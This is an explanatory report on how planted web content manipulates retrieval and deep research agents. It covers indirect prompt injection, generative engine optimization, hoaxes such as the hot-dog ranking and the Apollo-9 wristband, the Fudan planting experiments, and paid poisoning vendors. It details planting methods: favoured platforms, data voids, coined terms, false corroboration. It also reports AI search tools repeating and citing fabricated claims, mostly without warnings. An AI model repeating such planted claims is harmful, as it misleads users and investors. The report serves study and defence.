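# Manipulation of the sources that retrieval and research agents read

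## How a reading agent turns web pages into an answer

Reading agents are AI systems that search for material, read it and then answer a question, recommend something or write a report, without changing anything outside themselves. The most familiar example is a chatbot with web search. Each agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to answer in text. A search tool lets the model go beyond what it absorbed in training to use and cite newer, more detailed or private material, but it also gives whoever wrote that material some control over the answer. In source poisoning, someone exploits this control by planting or altering content so that an agent that reads it reaches the conclusion they want.

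### RAG, AI search and deep research

The simplest arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model to answer from. A company might use RAG to answer questions from its own manuals. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the program turns the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. One question usually triggers one retrieval, and few people can write to the collection.

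AI search replaces the closed collection with the open web. The model writes its own queries, sends them to a search engine, perhaps searches again, and gives a short answer with links. A deep research agent plans many searches, reads the results over several rounds and writes a long report with citations. Commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research can visit hundreds of pages in one session. Open-source systems tend to read fewer pages. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 28 different pages per question for one of them, STORM, and six for another, OmniThink.

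The table below follows a comparison by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*.

| | RAG | AI search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Curated or private collection | Open web, through a search engine | Open web, public forums, PDFs, private documents |
| Searches per question | One | Several | Tens to hundreds |
| Author of the queries | The user | The agent | The agent's planner and its sub-agents |
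| Output | Short answer | Short answer with citations | Long report with citations |
| Main harm from bad sources | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Misleading report that readers take for a research conclusion |

An attacker who wants to poison a RAG system must first get a document into its collection. Anyone can publish on the open web, but the attacker does not know which queries the agent will send and cannot be sure it will retrieve the page. If the agent writes a long report, a false sub-conclusion may appear among dozens of correct citations, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

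### The four stages of a research run

Luo and colleagues divide an agent's run into retrieval, planning, weighing evidence and writing the report. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of what such agents can do, treats searching and reading as a single stage of "web exploration". Luo and colleagues separate the two for security reasons, because fetching a bad page is a different failure from believing it. The stages also loop, since an agent goes back to searching after reading.

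In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a minimal set of tools for an agent. A search tool returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch tool returns the text of one page. A snippet is the short extract, often about 25 words, that a search engine shows with each result. The search company controls the ranking and the publisher controls the page, although members of the public control much of the page on sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit or Wikipedia. The agent chooses only its queries and which results to open.

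A reading agent often opens too few pages, and some websites block it, so for many pages it sees only the snippet. Yu and colleagues found that in 20 of 100 hard browsing tasks, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, relied on snippets without opening the pages behind them. Another model ran into anti-bot barriers in 392 of its 4,666 steps on the same kind of task.

**Planning.** The agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead agent devises a strategy and sends out several sub-agents to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. After the first round of searching, the agent bases later queries partly on what it has just read, so whoever wrote an early page gains some influence over them.

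To weigh the evidence, the agent sorts what it has collected, resolves conflicts and decides which claims to keep. Luo and colleagues report that most systems leave the model to judge credibility, with no explicit rules about which sources to trust. All of the evidence comes from outside authors. Agreement between pages is weak evidence that a claim is true, because one person can write several pages that support one another, a technique called false corroboration.

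This stage is a weak point even without an attack. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, examined about 1,000 reports and concluded that the agents understood their tasks well enough but struggled to integrate and verify evidence. Yu and colleagues looked for reports that ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on one source, often an early or prominent one. They found at least one of these problems in 10 of 100 reports from one open framework and 23 of 100 from another.

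**Report writing.** The model turns its evidence into prose and attaches citations. The planter needs no further access at this stage. A planted claim that has survived this far may appear several times in the report, each time with a link beside it. Readers seldom check a particular link. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement by Liu and colleagues, which found that sources fully supported only about half of the sentences in AI search answers. Checking the citations would not catch a planted claim, though, because the source does contain it. When a well-cited report repeats a planted claim and links to it, the claim gains credibility, which is called citation laundering.

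### What "read-only" rules out and what it leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as "read-only" if it does not modify its environment. The software running the agent may then skip asking the user for permission. A separate "open world" label marks tools that deal with outside parties and may therefore return untrusted content. A web search tool qualifies for both labels because it modifies nothing but may return false information.

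Read-only access prevents an agent from causing side effects such as deleting a database, paying an invoice or sending an email. (Its queries can still reveal to others what the user is working on, but that affects privacy rather than the accuracy of the answer.) The agent can still influence people and other agents through its report, which Luo and colleagues describe as the only outlet through which a deep research agent affects the outside world. A person may buy, invest or take a medicine because of the report, and another agent may take it as input. If someone publishes it, it can become a source for the next agent that searches the topic. Some recent products also combine research with functions that send emails, fill in forms or write code, so a false conclusion can lead to an action with no person in between.

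Whether a deep research agent counts as low risk depends on whether writing a report counts as acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents from 0 to 5 for efficacy, meaning their power to affect their surroundings. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment, but any agent with some influence scores between 2 and 4 in "mediated" environments, where its outputs take effect only through people. A deep research agent therefore scores 0 if only its tools are considered, but at least 2 if its influence on readers counts. The second reading fits better, because people commission these reports to act on them.

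The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), raises the same difficulty. It asks companies to estimate how much harm a failure would do and how likely it is. Under the framework, read-only access lowers the estimated harm because an agent that only reads a database cannot change it. Access to the open web raises the estimated likelihood because it exposes the agent to prompt injection and cyberattacks. An assessor who considered only whether the agent can read or write would miss the risk of a misleading report, which would show up mainly under another factor, the tolerance for error in the field where the company uses the agent.

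### What planters plant, and where

Planted text may contain either instructions to the AI or only data, such as a false test result, invented customer praise, or a true but one-sided fact. Placing instructions in material that the agent is supposed to treat as information is called indirect prompt injection. It works because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions in a page they are reading.

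Which defences can work depends on whether the planted text gives the agent commands or only supplies bad data. Developers have built filters that detect commands in web pages, and have trained models to obey only the user. Luo and colleagues argue that neither method can help when the planted text contains no commands. The user asked the agent to draw conclusions from data, so an attacker who supplies bad data is exploiting the agent's ordinary work.

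People who plant false text can also target a model's training. Such text may shape the model, and its influence then requires no search and lasts until someone corrects or replaces the model. Manipulation at reading time works only if a search returns the planted page when the user asks, and the page can no longer affect answers directly once it disappears. The two can look the same to a user, because the chatbot repeats a falsehood in both cases. A link to the planted page in the answer is good evidence that the agent read the page while answering.

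Attackers also differ in how much access they have. Those with the least publish pages on their own site and hope that a search will return them. Someone who edits an existing page, for instance by adding a comment to a popular forum thread, benefits from the rank and reputation the page already has. The strongest of the usual attackers control a slot in the search results, through an advertisement, a compromised search service or a malicious search tool, and do not have to compete for a ranking. Luo and colleagues also list people who attack through the questions they ask and people who only watch an agent's traffic, but neither group plants anything in the sources.

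Research has concentrated on attackers who publish their own pages, which 23 of the 34 studies reviewed by Luo and colleagues considered. Three considered edits to other people's pages, and two considered control of result slots. None covered an attacker who runs the search service, the crawler or another part of the agent's supply chain.

Most of the methods for manipulating what agents read come from search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher. SEO has always ranged from honest work, such as writing clear headings, to link spam and cloaking, in which a site shows one page to the search engine's crawler and another to human visitors. When AI systems began to answer from web pages, people began shaping pages to appear in the answers as well as in search results. Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice generative engine optimization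 (GEO) in a 2023 paper. It also ranges from honest editing to fabrication. SEO still matters because a page that no search returns cannot influence an answer, and early research agents inherited its distortions. Anthropic's developers, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, recalled that their first versions consistently chose content farms built for search engines over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice about source quality to the agents' prompts helped.

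### One planted sentence in one research run

Suppose a user asks a deep research agent which filter jug to buy for hard water. A planter has added one sentence to the end of a long forum thread, praising a jug called the Calvera, which does not exist. The agent runs three searches and receives four results from each, twelve pages in all. The planted sentence can drop out at any of these points:

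1. A moderator deletes the comment, or the search engine has not yet indexed it.
2. The thread ranks fifth in every search, and the agent receives only the top four.
3. The thread is among the twelve pages, but its snippet shows a different part of the discussion and the agent does not open the page.
4. The agent tries to open the thread and the site blocks it.
5. The full text arrives and the system trims it. Co-STORM, a relative of STORM, cuts the combined text of each round to 1,000 words, while OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report.
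6. The model reads the sentence and discounts it, because laboratory tests on three other pages favour another jug.
7. The report cites the thread for a tip about limescale and never names the Calvera.
8. The report names the Calvera, in fourth place.

The agent plans later searches from what it has read, which can also help the planter. If the planted sentence turns up in the first search, the agent's third search may be for the name "Calvera", and a page on the planter's own site would then have little competition in the results.

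Researchers repeat such runs many times and count how far the planted text gets. Here are invented results for 100 runs of the jug question, each ending in one report:

| Measure | What it counts | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Runs in which the planted text is returned to the agent | 60 | 60% |
| Citation rate | Reports that cite a page carrying the planted text | 45 | 45% |
| Mention rate | Reports that name the Calvera | 30 | 30% |
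| Conditional mention rate | Reports that name it, among the exposed runs only | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Top-pick rate | Reports that rank it first | 6 | 6% |

Exposure is counted before any trimming, so the model may not have read the sentence in every exposed run. Citation and mention are separate outcomes, as the limescale tip shows. Using an invented product makes counting simpler, because no report would name the Calvera unless the agent had encountered the planted text. With a real product, researchers would have to subtract the reports that would have recommended it anyway.

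If an agent mentions the promoted item only in runs where it received the planted text, the overall mention rate equals the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. When Zhang and colleagues simulated an edit to a single forum page, Co-STORM received the planted text in 60.6% of runs and named the promoted item in 50.6% of those, for an overall mention rate of 30.7%. A reported "success rate" could refer to any of these three figures. Luo and colleagues counted more than ten incompatible measures of success across their 34 studies and concluded that comparing the studies directly is almost impossible.

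## Two hoaxes by journalists and the rules that followed

In early 2026 a BBC reporter and a Chinese television programme each planted a false claim on the live web to see whether AI systems would repeat it. Several did within days. Companies and officials took notice, partly because anyone could understand what had happened. Neither the reporter nor the programme set out to measure how often such planting works, but a research team at Fudan University in China measured this in a paper that appeared in October.

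### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, followed up a tip from Lily Ray, a search consultant, that people were steering chatbots just by publishing articles on their own websites. He posted one page, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal site, which gets little traffic. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked himself first based on a recent contest in South Dakota. He had invented the contest and some of the colleagues he listed below himself; the other colleagues were real and had agreed to be included. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* gives his winning score as 7.5 hot dogs.

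Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking. Gemini copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat it, but Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was better at rejecting such pages or just slower to pick them up. If a system never retrieves a planted page, there is no evidence of whether it would have rejected it.

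When Gizmodo tried the question again later, AI Overviews answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a ranking that it labeled hypothetical. When asked for real data, it named Germain, called his title misinformation and linked to his page. Gizmodo took these answers as a sign that the companies had intervened. Press coverage may also explain the change, since by then a search could return articles explaining the hoax alongside the hoax itself. Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police who hula-hoop on duty. When the podcast's host looked them up during the interview, AI Overviews described the officers as real.

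Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title by publishing an article that put her first at a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. He suspected that more pages supported his claim by then. His BBC article had repeated the claim while calling it false, and a few blogs had picked it up. One failed attempt proves little, but it is what one would expect if a second planted claim has to compete with pages supporting the first.

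Germain also found commercial cases. AI answers falsely described one brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects, and drew on promotional press releases to name the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for holding gold in a retirement account. These cases matter more than the hot-dog hoax because people ask such questions and other pages exist to answer them. They are still single examples, and nobody counted how often the same questions produced a sound answer.

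### The wristband that did not exist

Every 15 March, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) airs an evening programme, known as 3·15, that exposes companies that cheat consumers. In 2026 it featured a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood sugar without breaking the skin. According to China Media Project, which follows the Chinese press, an industry insider invented the product for CCTV in one afternoon. He used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to produce reviews by customers and experts who did not exist, and published them.

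Reporters then asked two chatbots to recommend smart health bracelets. Jungco (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports in *China Probe* that both put the Apollo-9 among their top choices. A hidden camera recorded the operator behind Liqing saying that his industry was "basically poisoning" AI.

Accounts differ on how long this took. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. China Media Project reports that one popular chatbot recommended it soon afterwards and several platforms did so three days later. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that two models ranked it highly "within days". Some reporters may have been describing the first success and others the wider spread.

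The Apollo-9 result is more surprising than the hot-dog one because health bracelets are a crowded category with plenty of genuine reviews, while nobody else had ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten. The reporters had also asked about the category without naming the product. If the broadcast is accurate, a dozen invented articles outweighed the genuine reviews. But CCTV did not name the chatbots, so nobody can repeat the test, and producers making a television demonstration will naturally show an attempt that worked.

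ByteDance said that systems like Liqing did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That is probably true, but a model that reasons correctly from a false product review can still recommend a product that does not exist.

### A larger test with made-up topics

The Fudan team's paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), covers ten AI search tools, four from the English-language web and six from China. The team first looked at which websites each tool cites most. In March 2026 they put the same 120 questions to every tool and collected 17,211 citations. Baidu's Wenxin took 70.8% of its citations from just 20 sites, while the figure for DeepSeek, the least concentrated, was 20.5%. Google's AI search and xAI's chatbot, Grok, cited Reddit most often, and Perplexity cited YouTube most often.

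Many of the favoured platforms let the public publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and on 15 neither step was more than moderately difficult. Reddit was harder because new users are expected to build a reputation before they post, and moderators delete a lot of content.

In April they planted 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine platforms:

- a made-up engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", said to reduce cavitation in fuel tanks in microgravity;
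- an opinion on a familiar question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years;
- a made-up product, a split ergonomic keyboard.

Each article contained markers, which were invented names and exact figures that appeared nowhere else on the web, so a marker in an answer had to come from the planted text. For seven days the researchers asked all ten tools five questions on each topic, gathering 1,004 answers. Of these, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

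Eight of the ten tools cited the made-up concept within the week, including all four English-language ones: Grok, Google's AI search, Perplexity and ChatGPT. The other two topics mostly failed. The table gives the share of answers that cited a planted article, then the share that repeated a marker. It includes only answers from the day a tool first cited the topic onward, so the shares are higher than those for the whole week.

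| Tool | Made-up concept | Opinion | Made-up keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% / 53% | never cited | never cited |
| Google AI | 45% / 6% | never cited | never cited |
| Perplexity | 37% / 0% | 11% / 0% | never cited |
| ChatGPT | 35% / 10% | never cited | never cited |
| Doubao | 86% / 66% | never cited | 26% / 3% |
| Yuanbao (5 answers) | 100% / 0% | never cited | never cited |
| Kimi | 65% / 50% | never cited | never cited |
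| Wenxin | 64% / 48% | 13% / 7% | 13% / 13% |
| Qwen | never cited | 29% / 6% | 57% / 3% |
| DeepSeek | never cited | never cited | never cited |

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, drew the same contrast between the concept and the other topics for English-language readers. Perplexity linked to the planted articles in more than a third of its answers about the concept but never reproduced an invented detail. Doubao reproduced invented details in two answers out of three, a month after ByteDance had called it unaffected. The researchers did not score what an answer concluded, so an answer that cited a planted article to doubt it would still count as a citation.

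The team then tried ten more invented topics, this time everyday ones including a snack shop, a toy, a bookstore and a theme park, with three posts for each. Nine of the ten reached at least one tool. Over a week, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a marker, though DeepSeek again cited nothing. The one topic that failed was a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name and searched for something else.

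The Apollo-9's timing is disputed, but a first success within hours and a wider spread three days later are both plausible, because some tools cited the Fudan articles within a day and others took more than five days.

### Whether the hoaxes needed an empty subject

A sceptic could say that the hot-dog page succeeded only because a search had nothing else to return. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject with so little reliable material that a few pages can dominate the search results. If planting pages works only in data voids, it may have little effect on the questions people usually ask.

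The Fudan results give this objection considerable support. Many people have written about AI and junior programmers, and only three tools cited the planted opinion. Even after a first citation, its markers appeared in 3 of 85 answers, compared with 66 of 205 for the made-up concept. Markers for the keyboard, which had to compete with real keyboards, appeared in 4 of 85. Liu and colleagues do not attribute the drop to competition alone, because their topics also differed in novelty and in the kind of question asked. The results for the snack shop and the toy do, however, rule out the explanation that the tools avoid invented products as such.

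However, AI systems do not always use a planted page, even when almost nobody else has written on the subject. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids for *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. For each one, they invented a claim, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about it, and published a single page. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation.

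Much of the difference came from where the page was hosted. Guerra and colleagues put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and the remaining 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. The first two groups together succeeded 42.3% of the time. By subtraction, the third group had almost no successes. Liu and colleagues published 40 articles about obscure travel destinations on a self-hosted WordPress site, and none was cited within a week. One article was enough to get a citation on a platform that the tools already favoured. Germain's personal site was small, but it probably had some standing with search engines before he wrote about hot dogs.

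Good material on a subject does not always protect it either, because a planter can lead people away from that material. Guerra and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, taken from earlier research on search engines: coining a new term, reviving an outdated one, attaching a false claim to breaking news, suggesting a loaded question, and renaming something familiar. For example, two-factor authentication is thoroughly documented, but someone who has picked up the phrase "dual-proof login" on a forum may search for that instead and miss the documentation. The method depends on the user having heard the planter's words, which Guerra and colleagues assumed had already happened. They did not test broad questions such as which supplements are safe for children.

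In their test, only 26.8% of the planted content that the models cited or used came with a warning to users. A sceptical tone reduced the planter's success slightly, and the choice of model made no large difference.

A denial from the subject itself may not help much either. The search software company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker, Xarumei, and spread conflicting stories about it. It then asked eight AI platforms 56 questions and published the results in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, almost every platform used the false stories, although Xarumei's own FAQ page explicitly denied them. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that Ahrefs had missed the real significance of its findings. The experiment also has a clear weakness, because Xarumei had no history or reputation and its "official" site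 was just another unfamiliar page. A well-known company's denial might carry more weight.

Planting works far better where little else has been published, so the objection holds for the size of the effect. It is still a poor reason to dismiss the hoaxes, because people ask AI tools about newly opened shops, new products and yesterday's news, which may be covered by only a handful of web pages. The evidence that planting works on widely covered subjects is much weaker. It consists of the Apollo-9 broadcast, Germain's commercial examples and a few citations of the Fudan team's opinion piece.

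### When other sites copy the claim

A planted claim can also invent a topic that no other source covers. In January 2026, Lily Ray ran a test like Germain's by posting an AI-written article on her blog about a Google ranking update that never happened. Ray recounts in *The AI Slop Loop* that the article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews presented the update as fact within 24 hours.

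Ray's larger worry is that invented claims will spread from site to site. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* sets out her working theory. An AI-written article contains an invented detail, websites that generate their content automatically copy it, and more sites copy those. A search tool then finds several pages that agree, creating false corroboration that nobody planned, and the tool's own answer can be copied in turn. PPC Land reports that one such claim about search rankings was still circulating uncorrected months after Ray first spotted it. Her pizza test demonstrates only the first step, from one page to one AI answer. The later steps are her interpretation of what she has seen in her own industry.

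The hot-dog story shows that repeating a false claim can either strengthen it or help discredit it. Germain believed that his BBC article had strengthened his claim against Notopoulos's, even though he had written it to expose the hoax. ChatGPT later called the claim false on the basis of the same coverage. The effect may depend largely on whether the copies include the correction as well as the claim.

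AI tools can keep citing false articles after the originals are deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles after eleven days and kept questioning the tools for four more. Doubao cited the made-up concept on each of those four days, and several other tools kept citing deleted pages at a low rate. After the deletion, citations of the invented keyboard moved from Qwen to Doubao and Yuanbao. The researchers suspect the tools were relying on stored copies and outdated search indexes.

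### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policy. The policy now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, in addition to manipulating rankings. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google calls the change a clarification in its *Latest documentation updates*, and *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports the company's position that it was already enforcing these rules. If so, the rules already covered the hot-dog page in February but did not keep it out of AI Overviews.

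Google then released two spam updates, which are changes to the systems that enforce the policy. The first ran from 24 to 26 June and applied worldwide in every language, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026). The second ran from 18 to 21 August, as recorded in Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026). As of June, Google had not said whether it would police AI manipulation through a dedicated update or its usual automated detection and manual reviews.

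Catching offenders will be difficult. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that planted text reads like ordinary advice and sits on pages that AI tools would read anyway. Most of Google's policy describes techniques that leave traces, such as hidden text, stuffed keywords or mass-produced pages. The Apollo-9 articles might well fall under the rule against mass-produced pages. Germain's page used none of these techniques. Its only fault was that he had made everything up, which a spam filter cannot detect from the page.

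Google's main penalty, lowering the ranking of pages and sites, is also poorly suited to cases where the offender doesn't own them. If someone plants a recommendation in a forum thread, demoting the thread would bury the honest replies too. Google has a separate rule against outsiders exploiting a site's good reputation, but it expressly exempts forums and comment sections.

Google published a guide to help website owners appear in its AI features on the same day it changed the policy. It therefore lets them shape pages for AI answers but not manipulate the answers, and marketers do not know where it draws the line. Liu and colleagues note that an AI answer shows the address of a cited page but not who paid for the page. They suggest looking for campaigns instead of bad pages, using signs such as accounts that abruptly change subject or near-identical posts that appear on several platforms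 within minutes. They have not tested how many campaigns this would catch or how many honest publishers it would wrongly flag. The businesses that lose out can rarely help with detection, because no dashboard shows them when an AI answer has named an invented rival instead of them.

The policy applies only to Google Search, so it places no duty on ChatGPT, Grok or Perplexity.

### Paying for it in China

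Germain wrote his own page, but a buyer in China can easily hire someone to do it. Liu and colleagues posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a publication and paid a vendor $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put up 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. They made only one purchase and checked only one tool, so the test doesn't show how often vendors succeed.

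Other sellers charge much more. China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone, gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for a three-month subscription. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. Another seller said his customers "hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while doing it themselves. The South China Morning Post, as relayed by Jungco, puts the Chinese market at about 250 million yuan ($36 million) in 2025. Liu and colleagues also found five vendors serving the English-language market, at entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. However, most of the vendors they surveyed offered to monitor AI answers and write content, which can be honest work.

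When the Apollo-9 programme went out, China had no regulation specifically about generative engine optimization. Lawyers looked to existing statutes. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from an alliance of advertising lawyers, lists the main ones:

- The Advertising Law forbids false or misleading commercial claims and requires advertisers to identify advertising as such.
- The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions and the manipulation of reputations.
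- The Consumer Rights Protection Law gives buyers a right to truthful information.
- Rules from 2022 and 2023 require the providers of recommendation algorithms and public AI services to register or assess their systems, and the 2023 rules also require truthful output.

GALA thinks that these laws could easily cover the mass production of fake promotional content. If so, the Apollo-9 reviews would have broken the Advertising Law in two ways had they promoted something for sale, because they were false and were not marked as advertisements. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted by Caixin Global in August, was less confident. He argued that legislators had written the advertising and competition laws for traditional media, and that the definition of the offence, the division of liability and the penalties remained unsettled. The two views are compatible. A false advertisement is illegal wherever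 it appears, but the law does not make clear how to divide the blame in a case like the Apollo-9's, where the brand, the vendor, the publishing platform and the chatbot's developer all play a part.

GALA expected the gap to close, because the 3·15 programme often precedes a crackdown. After the programme exposed abuses in online advertising a decade ago, China substantially revised the Advertising Law and ran several enforcement campaigns. By spring 2026, officials and lawmakers were discussing a national AI law and adding a clause on AI data poisoning to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and more than ten companies had signed a pledge not to manipulate algorithmic results.

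Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China proposed a white list of trusted information sources, according to Cheng. Such a list would have kept out the Apollo-9 articles if it included none of the platforms that carried them. It would also let whoever drew it up decide what chatbots may treat as true. China Media Project raises a similar concern about the wider campaign against "AI poisoning", noting that officials describe a real consumer problem in the Communist Party's older language about ideological threats.

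### Answers for investors

Caixin Global's August report covered share prices rather than shopping. A leading executive in the trade told the magazine that listed companies now meet their public relations firms and optimization vendors before publishing earnings. The vendor records how AI tools answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then writes articles supporting the company's preferred account and spreads them across the platforms the tools draw from. Some clients want to bury bad coverage, and others want damaging material about a competitor. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month.

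Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. The Fudan experiments give reason to doubt this. Even for a concept that nobody else had written about, only Grok, Doubao and Yuanbao cited the planted articles in more than 80% of their answers after first finding them, and no tool repeated the invented details that often. A large company's results attract much independent reporting, so the claim is more believable for a small company in the first hours after an announcement, when little else has appeared.

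Some developers have added protections. Tencent's Yuanbao filters its sources in several layers, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. Caixin also cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to distort a model, but those documents were in the model's training data, not among the pages a tool reads while answering.

One academic quoted by Caixin recommends that investors put the same question to several AI tools and ask each for its sources. This has some merit because the tools draw on different parts of the web. Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each tool cited most and found that, for an average pair of tools, about a fifth of the sites on either list appeared on both. But a vendor who posts on enough platforms can still reach most of the tools, as the Fudan team did by posting about a made-up concept on nine platforms.

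## The experiments that began generative engine optimization

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*, which they presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2024. They wanted to help website owners, who stood to lose visitors as AI systems began answering questions directly instead of listing links. They asked whether owners could get a larger share of an AI answer by rewriting a page. The systems they tested are long out of date, but later researchers still use their list of methods and their questions, and marketers still quote their headline figure of "up to 40%".

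### Measuring a page's share of an answer

For each question, the team gave the text of Google's top five results to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and had it write an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again. The team sampled five answers each time because GPT-3.5's wording varies.

The questions came from GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 queries that the team collected from nine sources. It includes real Bing and Google searches, essay questions from All Souls College at Oxford, debate topics, and questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About 80% are requests for information, and the rest are searches for something to buy or for a particular website. The main results come from a test set of 1,000 queries.

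A search engine gives each page a rank, but an AI answer blends several pages into one text. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore measured how many of the answer's words cite a page, and gave less weight to words further down:

visibility = sum of (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

The sum covers every sentence that cites the page, and if a sentence has two citations, each gets half its words. The team then scaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer. They discounted later sentences on the assumption that people pay more attention to the top of an answer, but did not test this on readers.

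Suppose an answer has four sentences and 100 words, half of them citing source A and half source B:

| Sentence | Words | Source | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A | 0.78 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 20 | A | 0.61 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 20 | B | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 30 | B | 0.37 | 11.1 |

A has 35.6 weighted words and B has 20.5. Dividing both by 100 and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives A 63% of the visibility and B 37%, only because A comes first. Suppose B's owner adds a good quotation to the page, and the model doubles the length of sentence 3 to use it. B's share rises to 46%, a relative gain of about a quarter, and A's share falls to 54% although A's page hasn't changed.

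### Which rewrites helped

The team tried nine rewriting methods. The pages they chose started with 19.3% of the visibility, close to the one-fifth share expected for an average page among five.

| Method | Change to the page | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.3% | |
| Quotation addition | Adds quotations from credible sources | 27.2% | +41% |
| Statistics addition | Replaces general statements with figures | 25.2% | +31% |
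| Fluency optimization | Makes the text read more smoothly | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | Adds references | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | Adds specialist vocabulary | 22.7% | +18% |
| Easy-to-understand | Simplifies the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Authoritative | Adopts a more persuasive tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Unique words | Adds unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Keyword stuffing | Repeats words from the query | 17.7% | −8% |

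The "up to 40%" figure is the relative gain in the quotation row, where the absolute gain is about eight percentage points. Martinez (2026) complains in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that marketers have turned this figure into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment always included the rewritten page among the five sources, so it could not show whether a search would have found the page, and it did not count clicks or purchases.

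Aggarwal and colleagues also tried some of the methods on Perplexity, where quotations raised visibility by about a fifth and keyword stuffing lowered it by about a tenth. The team used only 200 examples and again skipped the search by uploading the texts as files.

In another test, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once, as might happen if everyone adopted the methods. Adding references raised the visibility of Google's fifth-ranked page by 115.1% and cut that of the first by 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics nearly doubled the fifth page's visibility and cut the first page's by more than a fifth. The researchers saw this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large ones. The same effect would help a planter, but only one whose page already ranked fifth on Google, and most pages never rank that high.

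### Where optimization becomes manipulation

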